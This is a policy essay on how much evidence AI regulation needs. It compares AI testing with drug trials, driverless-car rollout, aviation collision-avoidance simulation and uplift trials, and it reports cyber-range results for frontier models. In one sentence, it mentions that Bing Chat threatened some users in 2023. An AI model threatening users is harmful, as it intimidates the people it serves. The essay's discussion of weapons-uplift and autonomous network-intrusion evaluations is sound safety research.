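In one scenario, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. These cars are adopted faster and account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives in the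 long term in all of them and in the near term in most.

The argument assumes that cars improve by driving, as in Gans's model, so that a delay also postpones the improvement. If developers could make the same progress in simulation or with small supervised fleets, waiting would do less harm. The argument also assumes that the cars are 10% safer on the first day. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing even a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, so a regulator who follows the advice could unknowingly allow the sale of cars that are 10% more dangerous.

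RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling when a car is safer than a human driver. Kalra adds that a crash by even a relatively safe car could provoke a backlash that halts the industry, possibly leading to the greatest loss of life of all. She therefore thinks the right time to deploy is when cars are somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. A ban after one dramatic crash would also cut off the data that regulators could learn from.

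### How much evidence a rule needs

The regulator in the models weighs probabilities and acts, but in politics people also argue about who has to prove what. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harms from large AI models, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such harms. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, written by seventeen researchers, argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard.

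Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to argue against them. They object that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the Challenger space shuttle launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, a record consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

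Casper and colleagues also see a familiar delaying tactic in calls for more evidence. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more research before governments acted, and Casper and colleagues set quotations from those campaigns beside recent ones about AI to show how similar they are. They add that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that the researchers' article did not list. The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay and to insist on disclosure. But people also ask for more evidence when the existing evidence is weak, and we can't distinguish the two cases by similar wording alone.

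Their stronger argument rests on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Ignorance about risks can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule, such as a duty to register large models, because that rule helps reduce the ignorance.

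Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and require developers to register frontier models. Developers would have to document:

- each model's intended behaviour and basic facts such as its size
- their own risk assessments, and assessments by independent parties
- their plans for reducing risks to society
- how people use the model after release, and with what effects
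- their security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures

Authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals by February 2025, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute. American states have since imposed their own duties, notably through California's SB 53.

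The reason for making documentation compulsory is that companies have an incentive not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in court. If every developer must record its risks, companies are no longer safer leaving them unrecorded.

Most of the 15 goals would produce documents, which may be far from usable as data. For example, they need not include a comparator in a risk assessment or the exposure in an incident report. Reports on how people use released models come closest to usable data, provided regulators specify what to count.

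The two camps agree on more than their dispute suggests. The seventeen researchers had also called for a registry, incident reports and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about them. By 2025 many of these researchers were more specific, asking governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, track harm afterwards and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, likewise recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence a government should need before restricting what developers may build or release.

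### The case against early rules

Opponents of early rules worry that mistakes will last. A regulator has to write its first rules around the models it knows, and companies then build their compliance departments, products and lobbying around those rules. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Casper and colleagues agree that computation is a poor proxy for risk, but defend using it to trigger paperwork until governments can evaluate models well themselves. If the threshold becomes outdated, a registration rule causes some unnecessary paperwork, but a ban could stop harmless products or miss dangerous ones.

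Rules can also protect incumbents. A large company can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales, and it has the staff to help write the standards. Guerreiro and colleagues, whose own model favours approval, warn that dominant firms may shape policy to suit themselves and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation. Even the prospect of stricter law can affect innovation. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. The fall is harmful only if the lost inventions would have done more good than harm, which the figure does not measure.

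These objections are strongest against licensing and bans. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules cost less, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. Critics also fear that reporting requirements will lead to heavier regulation, but Casper and colleagues answer that if the reports persuade lawmakers to go further, evidence will have informed policy as it should. That is a fair answer to anyone who asks for evidence-based policy, although it assumes that lawmakers will read the reports sensibly and will also relax rules when the evidence is reassuring.

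In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes an alternative to direct regulation. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to take part, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Private certifiers might update their tests faster than a legislature could. But if Guerreiro and colleagues are right about optimism, the most overconfident companies might stay out, because a developer who expects no harm has little use for protection from lawsuits.

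### The evidence that reaches American agencies

If calls for evidence-based policy affect practice, the comments people send to regulators should cite evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. From 13,698 comments, they removed duplicates and attachments under two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664. They then used language models to extract the citations and checked samples by hand.

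Businesses gave fewer citations than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, trade associations, civil society groups, government bodies and universities gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that ranges from news articles to technical reports.

The study gives little support to the fear that companies use public comments to overwhelm agencies with technical material. Its findings also seem somewhat at odds with industry's demands for evidence. But a citation count does not measure the quality of an argument, and Tran and colleagues did not examine what each citation was for. A company's description of its own operating experience may be more informative to an agency than a long bibliography.

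About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the comment was submitted. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Agencies that accept only peer-reviewed work would lose much of the recent research, while those that accept preprints would have to judge their quality themselves.

More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis also cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. The 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies, so an agency that discounted only industry's evidence would miss much of the self-citation.

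Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this changed a decision, since many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules on all subjects and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Commenters also choose what to send, so an AI company can file a well-argued letter and leave out its internal test results and records of use.

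## Controlled trials before release: medicines and AI models

Companies that comment on AI rules choose which evidence to send, but drug companies have much less choice. Before selling a drug, a company has to show that it works and is acceptably safe, using a series of experiments that begins with animals and ends with hundreds or thousands of patients. The results of each experiment have to justify the next, slightly riskier one, so the series is a long-standing answer to the evidence bootstrapping problem.

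### From animals to Phase III

Researchers first test a drug on cells and animals. They raise the dose to see which organs the drug damages and to find the highest dose that does no visible harm. Some now also use computer models of patients. Most treatments never reach human trials. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, found that only 20% of 1,257 rodent studies led to a human trial of any kind. Of 83 drug therapies, three won approval as new treatments for the condition studied in the animals. Under looser definitions of success the number rises to seven, but six of those later had major safety problems that the animal studies had not predicted.

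To start testing a drug on people, an American company files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains results from animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and an ethics board must also approve the plan. Nobody knows yet whether the drug is safe for people. The FDA decides only whether the evidence is good enough to give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, which requires far less evidence than letting millions buy it.

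Trials in people then normally go through three phases.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question | Reasons to stop | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What doses can people tolerate? | Serious side effects | 68% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | Too few patients improve, or too many suffer harm | 36% |
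| III | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment, and is that worth the side effects? | Early results show clear harm, clear benefit or little hope of success | 44% (approved) |

The last column covers cell and gene therapies. *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the chance of eventual approval at 10.8% for a therapy in Phase I, 16.0% in Phase II and 44.1% in Phase III. Dividing each figure by the next gives the share of therapies that advance to the next phase. The approval rate for all drugs is similar, at about 10% of those that enter Phase I, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. The same review puts the cost of a new drug at more than $1–2 billion, about three-quarters of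 which is spent on candidates that fail.

Researchers write the stopping rules before a trial starts. In a common Phase I design for cancer drugs, three patients receive the same dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and if two or more do, the researchers stop raising it. A Phase II trial often treats a small first group and ends if fewer than a set number respond. In Phase III, an outside committee reviews the results as they accumulate, while the company and the doctors usually cannot see them. The committee must apply a stricter standard to early results, because testing the results five times at the usual 5% threshold would give a useless drug about a 14% chance of seeming to make a difference at least once.

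Even a successful Phase III trial is too small to rule out rare harms, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. For some serious diseases, they also approve drugs earlier, based on a surrogate measure.

### Why trials can settle a question

Suppose a drug does nothing, and 80% of patients with mild cases recover, compared with 40% of those with severe cases. Doctors decide who gets the drug, and 75% of the patients they treat have mild cases, compared with 25% of those they don't. Then 70% of the treated patients will recover and only 50% of the untreated ones, so the drug will seem to raise the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. Random assignment prevents this bias because the groups will differ only by chance in severity and in everything else that affects recovery, including things nobody has thought to measure.

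The control group shows what would have happened without the drug. Many patients get better anyway. Others feel better because they expect to, so control patients often receive a placebo that looks like the drug. Ideally, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received the drug.

Fixing the main outcome in advance stops researchers from picking the most favorable one afterwards. If a drug has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the 5% level.

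The number of patients depends on how small a difference the trial needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p and q at the 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

people, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If 40% of patients recover on a placebo and 50% on the drug, the trial needs about 385 people in each group. For a difference half as large, it needs roughly four times as many.

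A well-run Phase III trial produces usable data largely because of how it is designed. The outcome matters to patients, researchers know who took how much of the drug, a control group provides a comparison, and the protocol shows which results the company has to report. Companies usually discuss the main outcome with the regulator beforehand, so the result bears directly on approval.

### What the animals missed in 2006

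On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero had developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It binds to CD28, a molecule on the surface of white blood cells called T cells. Mouse studies had suggested that it would mainly stimulate the T cells that calm the immune system. Instead, it set off a *cytokine storm* in the men, a massive release of the signals that cause inflammation. All six were in intensive care within 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. They all survived, some with permanent injuries.

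The drug had also seemed safe in monkeys, and it took researchers six years to work out why. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the cells that caused the storm, effector memory T cells, carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys TeGenero had used. The men's starting dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed the monkeys, but a safety margin calculated from monkeys means little if the cells that cause the harm cannot respond to the drug in monkeys.

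*TGN1412*, a review of the case, notes that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, and that there had been too few tests on human cells.

The trial's small size limited the harm to six people, but the researchers could have limited it further. They dosed the men at about the same time, so nobody could learn from the first man's reaction before treating the second. *Living in LALA land?* credits an expert group under Gordon Duff with changing how researchers conduct first trials in people. European guidance from 2007 advised researchers to treat one person first and wait before treating others. For drugs with riskier mechanisms, it advised starting from the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans, instead of relying only on the highest dose that was harmless in animals.

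Six people were enough to reveal a reaction that affected everyone. If it had affected one person in 100, there would have been only a 6% chance of it appearing in any of the six. Small first trials are useful mainly for detecting dangers that are common and appear quickly.

### Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous things

The closest AI counterpart is the *uplift* trial. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do at a dangerous task or a harmless substitute for one. A developer can run such a trial before release, and the participants face little risk.

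*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of LLM assistance in a physical biology laboratory. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

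For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and received instruction only on safety. Their five tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had made them. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

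Four people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). More people succeeded at growing cells with AI (69%) than without it (55%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose whether to keep coming, and AI may have affected their choice.

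Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that the success rate for a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% chance, given the model's assumptions, that the true ratio was between 0.74 and 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

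In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, using models of about the same generation. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or wrote code for biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed. The design was only partly random because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

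The two results are not directly comparable, because one study measured correct answers and the other measured finished laboratory work. But they suggest that answering questions correctly is a poor surrogate measure for the ability to make a virus. A regulator who saw only the computer-based study would probably have overestimated what novices could do with the models of mid-2025.

Amazon ran a larger trial on one of its own models before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, another had only the internet, and a third wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Experts scored the plans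 without knowing which had involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. The trial therefore led to a decision, which few AI studies do. But its outcome measure was an expert's opinion of a plan that nobody could ethically carry out. The comparison for revised plans was also weak, because nobody revised a plan without the model, and people may improve a plan on the second day anyway. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance the groups by experience with language models, but this does not equalise other differences the way randomisation does.

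### Why failing to find an effect proves less for AI

A drug company runs a trial to find a difference. If the trial is too small, it will probably miss the benefit, and the company cannot sell the drug. An AI developer hopes to find no difference, because uplift means the model may be dangerous. A trial that is too small can therefore help the developer by missing the danger.

The wet-laboratory trial turned out to be too small for its main outcome. Its researchers had assumed success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records, whose forecasts were 12% and 27%, according to Hong and colleagues. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds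 of success. By the formula for trial size, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

The upper end of the confidence interval is more informative than the lack of a significant difference. It is a ratio of 2.62, which would mean that AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. If a regulator had decided beforehand that anything beyond a doubling was unacceptable, this trial would not have been enough to clear the models, but it would have been enough if the limit had been a tripling. No regulator had set a limit, so people could disagree about whether the result was reassuring.

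Drug regulators use this approach when a company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The company states the largest acceptable loss in advance, and the whole confidence interval has to stay within it. AI developers could set a limit on uplift in the same way. Amazon set its thresholds in advance, but it required proof that the model helped before calling the help material, and under such a rule a smaller trial is more likely to clear the model. For each type of weapon, Amazon compared roughly 45 people who used the model from the start with about 90 who did not, and corrected for the large number of measures, which made a real effect harder to confirm.

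*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for these trials. It recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, ten times as strict as the usual one. That is sensible for testing a company's claim that its model makes workers more productive. In tests for a dangerous capability, it would reduce false alarms but miss more real dangers. The paper also recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which a regulator could compare with a limit.

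### How quickly the results go out of date

The wet-laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025. Participants in the AI group got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. This is like changing the tablet near the end of treatment in a drug trial. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using one version of a model throughout a trial. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the model will be older by the time anyone reads the result. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended.

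By November 2026 there was evidence that the result no longer applied to the best models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis of the DNA task had counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the main obstacle appeared to be poor manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, which raises the success rate from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

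Bad advice from the models seems to explain part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. The 41% is probably too high a forecast, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been better at laboratory work. Old conversations cannot show what novices would do with better advice.

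Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its organisers for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Companies usually plan to release a model a few days or weeks after finishing it. The organiser therefore proposes separate trials about every six months, each covering several companies' models. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants have been recruited. Researchers could also recruit people continuously and give them new models as they become available.

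This would still leave each new model on the market for months before a trial covered it. The METR post accepts that delay only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release and the stakes in the meantime are tolerable. A company that has published a model's weights cannot tighten them afterward. The post also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, since good filters take months to develop.

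### An "FDA for AI"

*The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an AI approval system modelled on the FDA. The United States had taken the opposite position a month earlier. According to *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (IANS, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told a meeting of G20 countries that such a system would be a disaster. Sacks argued that new medicines can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. He added that existing laws already cover fraud, discrimination, defective products and other harms.

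Speed is a serious objection to copying the drug phases, but a weaker one to requiring any trials. Participants in the wet-laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, and most of the remaining time went on preparation that later trials could reuse. The reply about existing laws is also incomplete, because those laws mostly punish harm after it happens. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that enforcement often comes too late to repair the harm. Approval before sale requires the manufacturer to prove that the product is safe, rather than leaving the public or an agency to prove that it caused harm.

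*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues that AI models produce speech, so requiring approval before release could be an unconstitutional restraint on it. The article recommends voluntary testing, common standards and information-sharing instead. But under a voluntary system, the companies with the worst results have the most reason not to take part or publish.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), the best-known defence of the FDA's approach, examines how it could work for *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It draws largely on the FDA's oversight of medical devices, which are in some ways a better comparison than tablets because their effects also depend on where people use them and how skilled those people are. The paper also describes how the FDA approves the developer's testing protocol as well as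 judging the results, a practice that would be easy to transfer. An AI regulator with that power could set the largest acceptable uplift, require enough participants to test for it, and make the developer report the result whatever it was.

Approval itself is harder to transfer from medicines to AI. AI Now Institute (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach fits best for particular applications, where someone can check that the product is safe and works. Applying it to foundation models may raise problems that nobody can solve. An AI system that reads chest X-rays has a definite task, definite patients and a radiologist to compare it with, so researchers can test it much like a drug. Drug trials depend on all three of these features, and a general-purpose model lacks them.

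A regulator could not simply approve a safe amount of use for an AI model, because a model has no fixed dose. Drug researchers can find a dose that helps most patients and another that harms them. The help somebody gets from a model depends on their questions, the computing power the model uses and the tools they connect to it, and other companies may take months to build the best tools. In the wet-laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how heavily people used the models and whether they managed to grow cells.

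A general-purpose model also has no *indication*, the condition for which a regulator approves a drug. The indication determines which benefits justify which risks. Patients with cancer may accept severe nausea, but hardly anybody would accept it to cure a headache. To approve a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to weigh its help with homework and medical research against its help with fraud and weapons. The regulator could approve some uses and forbid others, as it does with drugs. Doctors can prescribe a drug for a use that the regulator has not approved, but the patient still needs a prescription and a pharmacist to get it. Anyone with access to a model can try to use it in a new way, and only the developer's safeguards can prevent that.

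Finally, an AI model has no equivalent of a patient population. Drug trials estimate an average effect on people like those who will take the drug, and those people bear most of the risk. The risk of misuse depends less on the average user than on the few who are both capable and malicious, and other people suffer the harm. A drug that cured one patient in 1,000 would fail almost any trial, but a model that enabled one malicious user in 1,000 to make a weapon might be unacceptable. A trial with 77 users would have only a 7% chance of including a person whom the model could help that much. Trials with novices also provide little evidence about experts, who may need less help to do something dangerous.

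These problems are less serious if a regulator uses trials to answer a narrower question than whether a model is safe, such as whether it makes a particular dangerous task much easier for a particular kind of person. If the upper limit of the estimated effect is too high, the regulator can demand better safeguards and another test, which is roughly what Amazon did voluntarily. The METR post suggests that trials could also check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. Many of those tests could once rule out danger because models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of them, and a high score doesn't show whether a novice using the model could do the work in a laboratory.

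## Simulation and test environments

Engineers who test aircraft collision-avoidance systems simulate most of the collisions, because they cannot run a randomised trial of real ones. A simulation can produce millions of dangerous events without hurting anyone. But every event follows from what the designers put into the model, so more runs will not reveal what they left out.

A regulator therefore has to judge the model before judging its results. The inputs should come from real measurements. The designers should have compared the output with events they did not use to build the model, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost any data it is fitted to. They should also state the conditions under which they have checked it. The amount of checking needed depends on the decision. V&V 40, an engineering standard that the FDA recognises for medical devices, bases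 it on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

### Near misses in the air

An *encounter model* is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come near each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US government, built one set from months of recordings by more than 100 radars. Its researchers estimated how often aircraft in each type of airspace climb, turn or change speed, and how these changes depend on each other. A computer then draws at random from the estimates to create new pairs of flight paths, a technique called *Monte Carlo* simulation.

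Engineers run each encounter twice, with the avoidance system and without it. They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is the

risk ratio = (collision risk with the system)/(collision risk without it)

Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 20,000 near mid-air collisions without the collision avoidance system and 3,000 with it. The risk ratio is 0.15, so the system removes 85% of the risk. Of the 3,000, perhaps 2,400 are ones the system failed to prevent and 600 are ones it caused by steering an aircraft into the path of another that would have missed it. The simulation can reveal the 600 because most of the encounters would be harmless without the system.

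With 3,000 events, the random error in the ratio is about 4%. Wrong assumptions can cause much larger errors. Suppose the system cuts the ratio to 0.1 when the other aircraft broadcasts its position, but only to 0.9 when it does not. Assuming that 10% of dangerous encounters involve aircraft that do not broadcast gives an overall ratio of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the true share is 30%, the ratio is 0.34. ASTM International's F3442 standard for small drones deals with this by setting separate limits of 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast and 0.30 for those that do not.

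A risk ratio also doesn't measure exposure to other aircraft. If drones without the system would have one near mid-air collision per 100,000 flight hours, a ratio of 0.15 means drones with it would have one per about 670,000 hours. The rate without the system has to come from counts of real traffic, and it will be higher near a busy airfield than over a desert.

The safety of a collision-avoidance system also depends on whether pilots obey it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, requires airliners' collision-avoidance logic to achieve a ratio of 0.04 when both aircraft have the system and both crews obey it. If the other crew has the system but ignores it, the required ratio is 0.32, eight times as high. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working systems collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed an air traffic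 controller's instruction to descend when its system was telling it to climb. The other aircraft's system had told its crew to descend, and the software failed to reverse that instruction. Engineers tested a correction in simulated encounters, and the European Union made the corrected version compulsory for new aircraft from 2012 and for existing ones by the end of 2015.

This is close to the best evidence simulation can provide, because the inputs are measurements, the comparator is built in, and the result must meet a numerical limit. Even so, the importance of one assumption about pilots became clear only after an accident.

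### Virtual patients

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An automated pump can read a sensor and choose the dose, but a bad algorithm could choose a fatal dose. Developers used to have to test their algorithms on animals before testing them on people.

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to replace that step. They based its model on chemical tracer measurements of how sugar and insulin moved through the bodies of 204 people without diabetes after a meal, then adjusted the model to represent type 1 diabetes. The simulator had 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. These patients varied as real ones do, so an algorithm that worked for the average patient could still fail for some of them.

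The researchers then checked that the simulator reproduced data from real patients: how far a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar across the population, the blood sugar traces of children in an earlier clinical study, and the traces of adults whose blood sugar doctors had deliberately lowered. In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-delivery algorithms. Within months the agency had allowed a human trial of an algorithm that developers had tested only in simulation.

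The FDA accepted this evidence for trying an algorithm on a few patients in hospital, with doctors watching, but not for selling a pump. Results from those patients provided the next check on the simulator. The simulator's developers cautioned that good results on virtual patients do not guarantee good results on real ones, and that the simulator is mainly useful for ruling out bad algorithms. The first version described a single meal well, but assumed that a patient's sensitivity to insulin stayed the same all day. Later versions let it vary over the day and modelled very low blood sugar better.

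The simulator did not have to be very accurate to improve on the animals it replaced. A dog's blood sugar responds to insulin somewhat differently from a child's, and no laboratory can keep 300 dogs that vary in the ways diabetic patients do.

### Replaying fatal crashes

In 2021 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published simulations of what its cars would have done in 72 fatal crashes that happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It reconstructed each crash and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated car running its software. Where both vehicles could be replaced, it simulated the crash twice, once for each.

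In 52 simulations, the Waymo car took the place of the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it took the place of a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind, and its software made no difference.

The first result is less impressive than it looks, since software that obeys speed limits and does not drink will avoid many of the crashes that speeding and drunk drivers start. The second result needs a human benchmark. In 2022 Waymo published a model of an ideal human driver who is never impaired and never looks away. In a set of 16 of the crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5% and the Waymo car avoided 75%. The benchmark is demanding, but the Waymo car avoided only two more crashes than the model driver.

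The larger problem is that the replays include only fatal human crashes. They can show how many of those crashes a driverless car would have prevented, but not how many new ones it would cause, because the sample leaves out every trip that a human driver completed safely. Encounter models do count the collisions that an avoidance system causes. No regulator had set a pass mark for the replays. Waymo has since accumulated crash rates from real roads, which reflect both prevented and new crashes.

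The UN forum that writes international vehicle regulations has a method, known as the multi-pillar approach, for combining simulation with other evidence. It begins with a catalogue of traffic scenarios. Developers then supply simulations, track tests and public-road tests, and an assessor audits how they manage safety. Monitoring continues after the vehicles go into use.

Simulation can test more variations of a scenario than anyone has time to drive. For example, a car might cut in from the next lane at any of ten distances, ten speeds and ten rates of braking, which makes 1,000 combinations. A developer can simulate all of them and drive perhaps 20 on a track. If the simulated and real cars stop at about the same distances in those 20, the assessor has some reason to trust the simulated results for the other 980. The road test can then reveal situations missing from the catalogue of test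 scenarios.

The UN guidelines list five properties of a simulation for assessors to examine: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skill its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles include a similar check for manufacturers that rely on simulation. These checks are sensible, but they mostly specify what to examine, not how closely a simulation must match real data.

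### What capability evaluations and cyber ranges measure

Most evidence about frontier models before release comes from capability evaluations, which usually measure the share of tasks a model completes. Cybersecurity suits this approach because success is easy to verify. In a common format called capture the flag, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that such exercises soon become too easy. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. AISI points out that these tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out the whole attack, finding its own way from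 one machine to the next and recovering when something fails.

AISI's first range of this kind, The Last Ones, had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had left a route for the attacker to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the next, much harder test, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing and building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models attempted the test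 without human help.

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

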